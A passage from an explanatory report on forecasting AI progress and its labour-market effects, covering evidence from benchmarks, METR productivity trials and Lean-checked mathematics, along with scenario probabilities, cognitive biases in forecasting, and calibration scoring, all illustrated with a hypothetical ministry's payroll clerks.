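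A contaminated test gives a ratio near 1, so it should leave a forecast unchanged and is not evidence that the system is weak. People who dismiss AI progress often cite contamination without considering that scores also rose rapidly on tests designed to resist memorisation. On ARC-AGI-2, which uses unfamiliar visual puzzles, one Google model scored about 85% by February 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best score listed rose from roughly 11% among the early results to 37%. Some of those gains may reflect training aimed at the format of the tests, but probably not all of them do, because AI systems have since achieved results on problems that had no known answers to leak.

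Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that outsiders keep secret, refresh every month or generate on the spot. The ministry could build a small test from last month's payroll, with the names removed. No developer could have trained on it, and the clerks already know the right answers.

### Programmers who felt faster

The sixteen programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI tools had sped them up, but the tools had slowed them down. METR randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The trial became a favourite of sceptics, and it remains a good reason to distrust self-reports.

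METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time that tasks took with AI:

| Trial | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Enthusiasts posted that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, based on the middle row. *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) objects to this claim. The figure comes from ten people, its interval includes zero effect, and METR considered its own data unreliable.

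The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time on four and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 hours out of 100. If the programmer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away.

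METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, gives this some support. It found a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If programmers can identify such tasks in advance, keeping them out of the study would hide part of the benefit. METR (2026) went further in a progress report, saying that newer models appeared to cause "material acceleration". So the enthusiasts misread the study but were probably right about the direction of the effect.

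The refusals are better evidence than the programmers' estimates of their own speed, because people gave up paid work when they refused. They still don't measure output, because people will give up pay for comfort as well as for speed. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. A payroll clerk might likewise use AI to produce three times as many reports without tripling the value of the work, because nobody needed most of the extra reports.

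### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics offers some of the strongest evidence about AI, because a computer can check a proof. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and every step of its proof in the programming language Lean, and Lean's checker rejects any step that does not follow. The checker would almost never accept a false theorem, so its acceptance is very strong evidence that the theorem is true.

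The ratio applies to the theorem in the code, but the paper may claim something broader. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. In a passage quoted by the mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code stated the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary, which Xena calls "already an impressive achievement".

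OpenAI's December release shows the same distinction. It consists of six papers arguing against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must match the standard sphere in its smooth structure. One counterexample would disprove it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that, in a public run of the code, Lean accepted a proof of one. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the checked theorem concerns a single space, so a reader who wants to rely on the broader claim has to consult the papers.

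The three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew from its October release are a poor reason to doubt the rest, although sceptics often cited them. OpenAI withdrew them within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. They made up 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, and a few mistakes would be likely in a collection that size even if nearly all of it were sound. A recent bug in the Lean checker is also a poor reason to dismiss the Lean proofs altogether, as some people did. Such a bug matters only if a false proof happens to exploit it, so it can't plausibly account for hundreds of results.

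Sceptics would do better to ask about the failures. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, or about 9%. In mathematics that is a major success, because failed attempts do little harm and a checker can pick out many of the successes. A payroll system that got only 9% of payslips right would be useless, and it would be harmful if nobody could tell which ones were right. Anyone extending the mathematical results to office work has to show that office work has something like a proof checker.

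The people best placed to spot exaggeration were among those who accepted that AI had advanced. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but they also warned that rushing to translate all of mathematics into code could do lasting damage. In a note introducing Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Kevin Buzzard admitted that in 2024 he probably wouldn't have believed a description of how mathematicians work in 2026. Calling that description hype would have been a mistake, and even an eminent expert would probably have made it.

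### Spending as evidence

Investors and companies back their expectations with money, which seems more convincing than talk. In early 2025 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of signals that planners might rely on. They rate capital investment, growth in computing power and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and forecasts of specific years and of economic effects as low.

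The study's rating for investment is hard to reconcile with the rest of its analysis. A note explains that the ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Yet the study describes the investment signal as circular, because the companies that spend the most also make many of the boldest forecasts. The forecasts justify the spending, and when observers then cite the spending as confirmation of the forecasts, they count the same evidence twice.

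Companies might also spend heavily because they fear a rival, without being convinced that transformative AI is near. If Google's managers thought there was only a 10% chance of that, they might still build data centres because losing the race would be ruinous. Sarma and colleagues add that a few very rich companies may lack equally attractive places to put their money. Heavy spending would be likely in all these cases, so the ratio is modest. The ministry might reasonably use 1.5, as it did for the payroll announcement.

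Spending is much more informative about resources than about capabilities. A finished data centre can train and run AI systems whatever its owners believe. It makes sense to rate spending highly as evidence for a forecast of how much computing power will exist in 2028, but not for a forecast of what AI will be able to do with it.

### Expectations that change the outcome

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and researchers, which speed progress up, while gloomy forecasts may leave a field short of both.

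Moore's law is an example of a prediction that helped bring about the advance it described. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a regular pace, and the semiconductor industry turned the observation into a timetable. Chipmakers, their suppliers and governments planned around it, and firms expected to lose customers if they fell behind. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The expectation could work only because the doubling was physically possible.

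Claims about AI can change what happens, which complicates the test for announcements. A false claim that a payroll system works today may raise enough money to build one that works in 2029. The forecaster should then leave the estimate for today almost unchanged and raise the one for 2029. The ministry's own predictions can also affect the outcome. If it predicts that payroll jobs will disappear, school-leavers may avoid the training, and employers who cannot find clerks may buy AI systems sooner. The prediction could also provoke a union campaign that delays those purchases.

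One episode suggested that even a scenario can have such effects. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI has displaced masses of office workers, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2026). The essay clearly stated that it was not a prediction, according to DePorre (2026).

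On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.04%. Software shares dropped 3.82%, and IBM lost 13.15% in its worst day since 2000. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared that work to the 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened thousands of Americans even though it included occasional reminders that it was a play.

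The fall in the index is poor evidence that the essay moved the market. Falls of 1% are ordinary, and Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, names a second cause. The Supreme Court had just struck down President Trump's tariffs, and Trump had announced new ones at rates that kept changing. Individual share prices are better evidence. Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, all software firms named in the essay, each fell more than 9%. A tariff dispute is unlikely to explain why investors sold those companies in particular.

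But news about AI products could have had the same effect. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study that started from a list of 32 companies, found that prices moved unevenly around 24 February, falling most sharply among firms whose revenue was most directly threatened by "accelerated modernization". Traders may have been reacting to real competition and found an explanation for it in the essay.

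Fortune (2026) reported warnings that panics set off by unverified stories could slow the economy, which would make a story about a downturn partly self-fulfilling. The effect was probably small. Edwards quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10% fall in share prices, sustained through the second quarter, would take about half a percentage point off US growth in 2026. If the effect is proportional, a lasting fall of 1.04% would take off about 0.05 points. Share futures were already rising slightly the next morning.

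The ministry has more reason to worry about how people read scenarios. If it publishes one in which most payroll offices close by 2030, it should expect newspapers to report the closures as its forecast, even if it states on the first page that the scenario is not a forecast.

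## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The UK Government Office for Science and the OECD both published AI scenarios without saying how likely each one was. A minister who has to plan for five scenarios with one budget will want to know. Many scenario planners refuse on principle to assign probabilities, while researchers who study forecasting think a rough number would do less harm than none.

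### The dispute, premise by premise

Planners who leave out probabilities usually argue that nobody has a sound basis for them. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes a method developed at Oxford in which a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". In their view, nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. If the UK office had given its Take-Off scenario a 25% chance, readers might have thought the figure was measured when it was a guess.

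A guess can still contain information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Rounding the numbers to match the vaguer phrases that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely", made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions were meaningful. But the tournament's questions were about precise events in the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argue for using probabilities, yet they concede that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away. The end of 2030 is four years away, so the tournament gives little support for distinguishing a 25% chance of Take-Off from a 30% chance.

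Shell's planners had a different reason for avoiding probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. Probabilities must add up to 100% across a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can list every form the labour market might take in 2035. Risk analysts deal with this by adding a residual category for "other". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, object that admitting to unknown outcomes doesn't stop anyone from being surprised by them. That is true, but a ministry that assigns them a 10% probability has a reason to keep some of its money uncommitted.

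Planners also fear that readers will prepare only for the scenario with the highest probability, as some surely would, bringing back the single expected future that Kahn and Wack wanted to escape. But readers choose favourites even when the scenarios carry no probabilities. The UK's health department, for example, dropped both slow-progress scenarios from a set without them. If the department had been required to write "under 5%" beside those scenarios, colleagues could have challenged the figure.

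The Oxford method also assumes that people think more broadly when asked what is plausible than when asked what is probable. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in a simulated planning exercise during the coronavirus pandemic. Participants gave low and high values for outcomes such as deaths from the virus, or for developments in the British housing market. The researchers asked one group for extreme but still "plausible" values, a second for extreme but still "probable" values, and a third for "surprising" values. The first two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis found that participants understood the two words in much the same way. The third group gave more extreme values. A workshop leader who wants the ministry's staff to think more broadly should therefore ask them for a surprising fall in clerical vacancies.

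Forecasting researchers also argue that anyone who chooses scenarios and funds preparations has already acted on probabilities. The ministry has no scenario about an alien invasion because nobody there thinks one is likely enough. Suppose it pays 10 million for a training centre that would save 50 million if AI progress accelerates and nothing otherwise. If it cares only about the average cost, it has acted as though acceleration had at least a 20% chance (10 ÷ 50). A cautious ministry might pay at 5%, just as people buy insurance even though they lose money on it on average, so outsiders can't work out its exact belief from its budget. That is a good reason to write down the estimate and the degree of caution separately, so that critics can dispute either.

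Some scenario exercises don't need probabilities. Ramirez and colleagues aim to expose the "ghost scenario", their term for the future that people take for granted when they set a strategy. Executives at the British insurer Unum Limited assumed that AI would disrupt employment only moderately. The company's planners wrote accounts of life in 2040 that varied whether AI displaced workers or created skilled jobs, and how far the government intervened. Executives didn't need to know how likely each future was to ask whether their strategy would survive it. Managers at the companies involved co-wrote the article that reports the method's benefits, so it is weak evidence that the method improves decisions, but the purpose is reasonable. Probabilities become hard to avoid only when the ministry has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each future.

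### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it is still only about 35%. Adding a step can only lower the probability, yet it often makes the story more convincing.

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future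 that contains both also contains the suspension. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was higher for the two together, at 0.47%, than for the suspension alone, at 0.14%.

The forecasters made the same mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, about oil. They gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American consumption, but 0.36% to a fall of that size together with a dramatic price rise. A group of 245 students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

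Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group of forecasters saw only one of the statements, so the result can't be explained by the first group taking "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". More charitably, the question about Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to suspension that the first group had failed to imagine. Either way, a planner can't trust a probability that rises when somebody adds a cause to the story.

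The wording of the question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of the students. That share fell to 25% when the question concerned 100 men and asked how many belonged to each group, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. The ministry could similarly ask its forecasters to imagine 100 versions of 2030 and estimate the number in which clerical employment has fallen by a quarter, then the number of those in which AI was the cause.

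Critics of AI forecasts sometimes make the opposite mistake. They multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps and treat the result as the probability of its ending. But if the ministry's story about clerks has an 11% chance and the forecast for the same fall in employment is 30%, other routes to that fall must account for the remaining 19 points. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios lead people to underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many individually unlikely ways. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main tool for estimating probability.

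### Why a list of futures adds up to too much

Imagining several futures creates a different problem, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained in 1994 with support theory. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. They compare the support that comes to mind for one description, *s(A)*, with the support for the alternative, *s(B)*, and their probability for A is *s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))*. Breaking a description into parts, or unpacking it, usually brings more support to mind. In one experiment, students on average gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

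The formula shows how the probabilities people give to a set of scenarios can add up to more than 100%. Suppose the evidence gives four futures one unit of support each. A person judging the first should compare its one unit with the three units for everything else, which gives 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. But because "everything else" is vague, the person might think of only 1.5 units of support for it. The answer is then 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. If the person judges all four futures this way, the total is 160%.

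Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found a total almost this large among real experts (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005, summarised in Econlib, 2006). At the start, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. After they imagined detailed ways in which Canada might break up, the average expert's probabilities for all the possible outcomes totalled 158%. Experts who imagined futures for the Japanese economy also ended up with totals above 100%.

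The exercise made the experts less accurate as well, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen. "Foxes" judging their own subject were affected most. Foxes are Tetlock's term for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas, and they usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain events with one theory. The hedgehogs were less affected here because they tend to dismiss odd possibilities.

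The loss of accuracy partly reflects which events Tetlock chose. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise might have made the experts look accurate. The total of 158% is an error whatever happened to Canada. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and turn a 40% estimate into about 25%, but it would not correct the imbalance if estimates for vivid futures had risen more than those for dull ones.

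People can learn to avoid totals like these. In *Better forecasting*, Collins writes that forecasters in Tetlock's later tournament project received less than an hour of training a year. Some studied probabilistic reasoning and others studied scenarios. The scenario course taught that the probabilities of the options must add up to 100%. Collins calls the programme a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgement, though the overall result doesn't show how much this one rule contributed.

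People also tend to give too little probability to whatever a list omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave participants shortened lists of reasons a car might not start, and the participants put far too little probability on "all other problems". The ministry should therefore ask its forecasters to set a probability for "none of these scenarios" before they read the scenarios.

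### Scenarios that add up to one

To give scenarios probabilities, planners have to define them so that no two can both happen, and add a residual category for everything else. The UK's three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, are a good starting point. The ministry would still need to set exact boundaries between them and name the people who will decide which one fits. The residual category would cover futures that fit none of the three, such as a war that destroys most of the world's data centres.

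Suppose the ministry's forecaster assigns a probability of 20% to slow progress, 45% to continued progress, 25% to accelerated progress and 10% to the residual. The forecaster then estimates the chance under each scenario that clerical employment will fall by a quarter by the end of 2030. Multiplying each estimate by its scenario's probability and adding the results gives the overall chance.

| Future | Weight | Chance of the fall in that future | Contribution |
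|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 20% | 5% | 1.0 points |
| Continued progress | 45% | 30% | 13.5 points |
| Accelerated progress | 25% | 90% | 22.5 points |
| Residual | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 40.0 points |

The total is 40%, but the same forecaster had earlier given this event 30%, so one of the numbers has to change. An economic sceptic, who expects employers to adopt even excellent systems slowly, would lower the chance under accelerated progress from 90% to 50%, which would bring the total back to 30%. A forecaster who stands by the 90% should raise the overall forecast to 40%. Without the table, the ministry might never have learned that its forecast depended on this crux.

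The table's least reliable entry also has little effect on the total. Nobody can say much about clerical jobs in futures that nobody has described, so the 30% in the residual row is little more than a placeholder. But changing it to 0% would bring the total to 37%, and changing it to 100% would bring it to 47%. The probability assigned to the residual row matters more. A ministry could check that probability against older scenario sets by counting how often events turned out in a way that none of the scenarios described.

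These weights apply to broad groups of futures, and any single story within a group is much less likely than the group as a whole. The UK's five full scenarios represent five of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores. Giving them probabilities that added up to 100% would imply that the other 15,620 combinations could not happen. The ministry could avoid this by assigning every combination to the scenario it most resembles and weighting the resulting five groups.

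Some authors state that their scenarios are not mutually exclusive, meaning that more than one can come true. Planners can't weight such scenarios directly. For example, one scenario might describe a single company dominating AI, with a 50% chance, and another a wave of AI-assisted hacking, with a 40% chance. If there is a 20% chance that both happen, the chance of neither is 30%, not the 10% left after adding the two figures. The planner first has to divide the possibilities into four exclusive cases: domination alone (30%), hacking alone (20%), both (20%) and neither (30%). Five overlapping scenarios would need 32 cases, so it is usually easier to redraw the scenarios so that they don't overlap.

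### When opinion has two peaks

The 40% is enough for someone making a single bet on the fall in clerical employment, but it doesn't describe any of the futures in the table, where the chance is 5%, 30%, 90% or 30%. If the chance were 40% in all four, the overall figure would be the same, but finding out which future was arriving wouldn't change the forecast. With the table's figures, finding out would change it by 25 percentage points on average. A ministry that publishes only the 40% leaves out how much the forecast depends on which future arrives.

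Averages are even less useful when experts fall into two camps. Suppose half of them expect 10,000 clerks to need retraining by 2030, and the other half expect 200,000. The average is 105,000, which nobody expects. If the ministry paid for 105,000 places and either camp was right, it would have 95,000 too many or 95,000 too few. The median would be 10,000 if the low camp had one more member and 200,000 if the high camp did, so the choice of one panel member could change the official forecast by a factor of 20.

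The ministry would do better to report both peaks and the share of experts at each. It could then pay for 10,000 places now and sign an option for more, a choice it would not reach from the average. It still has to judge how likely each camp is to be right from the camps' arguments and past forecasts, because the share of experts in a camp is not that probability.

### Attempts to join the two methods

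Scoblic and Tetlock propose keeping scenarios for the distant future and using forecasts to find out which one is approaching. Analysts write a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, and skilled forecasters estimate the probability of each answer. Each question must pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the national statistics office report fewer than 50,000 payroll clerks for December 2028?" passes this test, but "Will AI transform payroll work?" does not.

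Their main example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". To see whether China was heading for triumph, they would ask whether it would control Itu Aba, an island Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. A third question asked when a Chinese television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

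Unlike an ordinary list of warning signs, forecasts can be useful before an event happens. If forecasters raised the chance of China taking the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy could already act on that change. A varied cluster also makes analysts less likely to read too much into one dramatic event, which they are prone to do because people who have imagined a scenario tend to see signs of it everywhere.

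The examples also show that good questions are hard to choose. China did not take the island in 2020, and its official growth rate for 2023 was about 5%. Neither result is much evidence about 2050, because both were likely even if China was on course to dominate the world. Scoblic and Tetlock say analysts should choose questions for their diagnostic value, but they don't explain how to measure it.

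McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed such a measure at the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree starts from a distant question and branches into earlier events that would change a person's answer to it. The measure, value of information, depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to an earlier question to change the forecast on the distant question.

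A simplified version shows how this works with the ministry's 40%. Suppose there is an even chance that a large insurer will agree by 2028 to cover payroll errors made by AI. The forecaster would raise the chance of the fall in clerical employment to 60% if the insurer agrees and lower it to 20% otherwise, so the forecast will move by 20 points either way. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that parliament will abolish payroll offices, which would make the fall certain. Abolition would move the forecast by 60 points, but it almost certainly won't happen, and when it doesn't, the forecast drops only to about 39.4%. The average movement is 1.2 points. The insurer's decision is therefore much more useful to watch, even though the law would be more dramatic.

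McCaslin and colleagues used trees to study whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would cause specified kinds of serious harm, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how each answer would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

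The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

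The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because the people who wrote the popular questions weren't trying to shed light on extinction. The scores also came from only eight people, who made difficult estimates very quickly. The measure records how much forecasters *expect* to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the first questions are settled in 2030. The study still supports the modest conclusion that asking experts what would change their minds produces better indicators than using the questions that attract the most forecasters.

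The full process is too much work for most ministries, since it took more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions. The researchers recommend turning only one or two events per interview into questions. The labour ministry could interview ten people, including payroll managers and people from each side of the debate about AI progress, and keep the five questions that best distinguish between its scenarios.

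Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to be conditional on decisions as well as on events. For each scenario, the ministry should therefore ask how likely a clerk who loses a job in 2029 is to find another within six months, with and without the retraining scheme. If forecasters expect the scheme to help only when AI progresses slowly, its value depends on the scenario in which the fewest clerks are likely to need it.

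## Calibration: scoring and updating forecasts

The labour ministry's forecaster has given slow AI progress a 20% chance, continued progress 45%, accelerated progress 25% and everything else 10%. These probabilities alone don't show whether the forecaster is any good. The ministry can check how often the forecaster's earlier predictions came true, and whether the forecaster changes the probabilities by the right amount when evidence arrives.

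### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose the forecaster has already answered 100 yes-or-no questions. Of the 50 events given a 20% probability, ten happened, which is 20%. Of the 30 events at 60%, 15 happened, which is 50%. Of the 20 events at 90%, 14 happened, which is 70%. A calibration curve plots these frequencies against the stated probabilities, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the points fall further below the diagonal as the probabilities rise, so the ministry should read this forecaster's next "90%" as closer to 70%.

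A short record can easily mislead. If events a forecaster calls 90% likely actually happen 75% of the time, about a quarter of all sets of ten such forecasts will still have at least nine come true.

The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is also a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite when an event happens that the forecaster gave a probability of 0.

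Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier penalty of 0.21 if they report 70% (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), and 0.30 if they report 100% to sound more decisive.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose 50 of 100 payroll offices will close, and three forecasters estimate each office's chance of closing.

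| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% for every office | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Informed | 80% for 50 offices, of which 40 close, and 20% for the rest, of which ten close | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 99% and 1% for the same two groups | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The first two are both perfectly calibrated, but only the informed forecaster can tell the ministry where to send its retraining staff. This second quality is called resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) prompts AI models to aim for both calibration and resolution. The Brier score combines the two. It starts from 0.25, the penalty for always forecasting the average rate, and subtracts 0.09 for separating the groups (each group's rate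 is 0.3 away from the average, and 0.3² is 0.09). The overconfident forecaster gets the same reduction, but also a penalty of 0.19², or about 0.04, for claiming 99% when the true rate was 80%.

The overconfident forecaster does better than the cautious one on the Brier score but much worse on the logarithmic score. The ministry should therefore choose a score before it knows the outcomes. If it would cancel a scheme because of a 1% forecast, the logarithmic score is better because it most heavily penalizes the mistakes that would hurt the ministry most.

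### The record on AI

None of this works directly on the ministry's four probabilities, because only one version of 2030 will happen. If progress accelerates, that won't show whether 25% was too low, since events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The best-known study of older predictions is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and forecasting a machine that has never existed involves neither repetition nor quick feedback. As expected, the dates varied widely, and experts commonly differed by 50 years. The most common choice was a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which accounted for 21 of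 the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's often-cited finding that experts know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column in question recorded how each person had reached a prediction, not whether the person was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. Among AGI researchers,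 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups therefore differ, though the samples are small. Dates about 20 years away are still popular, but less so than the original study found. Such a date is convenient because it is near enough to matter but far enough away that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong.

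Better evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have since resolved. The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH and QuALITY are benchmarks of mathematics and reading comprehension, respectively.

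| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong, and the difference is easier to see in the logarithmic score than in the Brier score. On the Olympiad, the logarithmic penalty is 3.8 for the superforecasters' 2.3% and 2.5 for the experts' 8.6%. The Brier penalties are 0.95 and 0.84.

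The same people were too optimistic about green energy, so general pessimism about technology can't explain these misses. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

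Accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with people's views on long-term risk. With only 38 resolved questions, the analysis could easily have missed a modest link. Even so, a ministry can't settle an argument about 2040 by asking who best forecast the 2024 benchmarks. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 9%.

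### Questions that separate the scenarios

Forecasters can update before 2030 by looking for earlier events that some scenarios make much more likely than others. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does this with Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI". Redwood gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all but wishes it had included intermediate ones, so the post works out what the period up to 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely.

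The ministry might ask whether, by the end of 2027, an independent auditor will report that an AI system has run a 500-person firm's payroll for a month without help. The forecaster puts the chance at 5% if progress is slow, 30% if it continues, 70% if it accelerates, and 30% in the residual scenario.

| Future | Weight now | Chance of a yes | Weight after a yes | Weight after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
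| Slow progress | 20% | 5% | 3% | 29% |
| Continued progress | 45% | 30% | 39% | 48% |
| Accelerated progress | 25% | 70% | 50% | 12% |
| Residual | 10% | 30% | 9% | 11% |

To get the new weights after a yes, the forecaster multiplies each scenario's weight by the chance of a yes under that scenario. The results are 1.0, 13.5, 17.5 and 3.0 points, which add up to 35. Dividing each by 35 gives the fourth column, which adds up to 101% because of rounding. The total, 35%, is also the forecaster's overall chance of a yes, and the ministry can score it like any other forecast.

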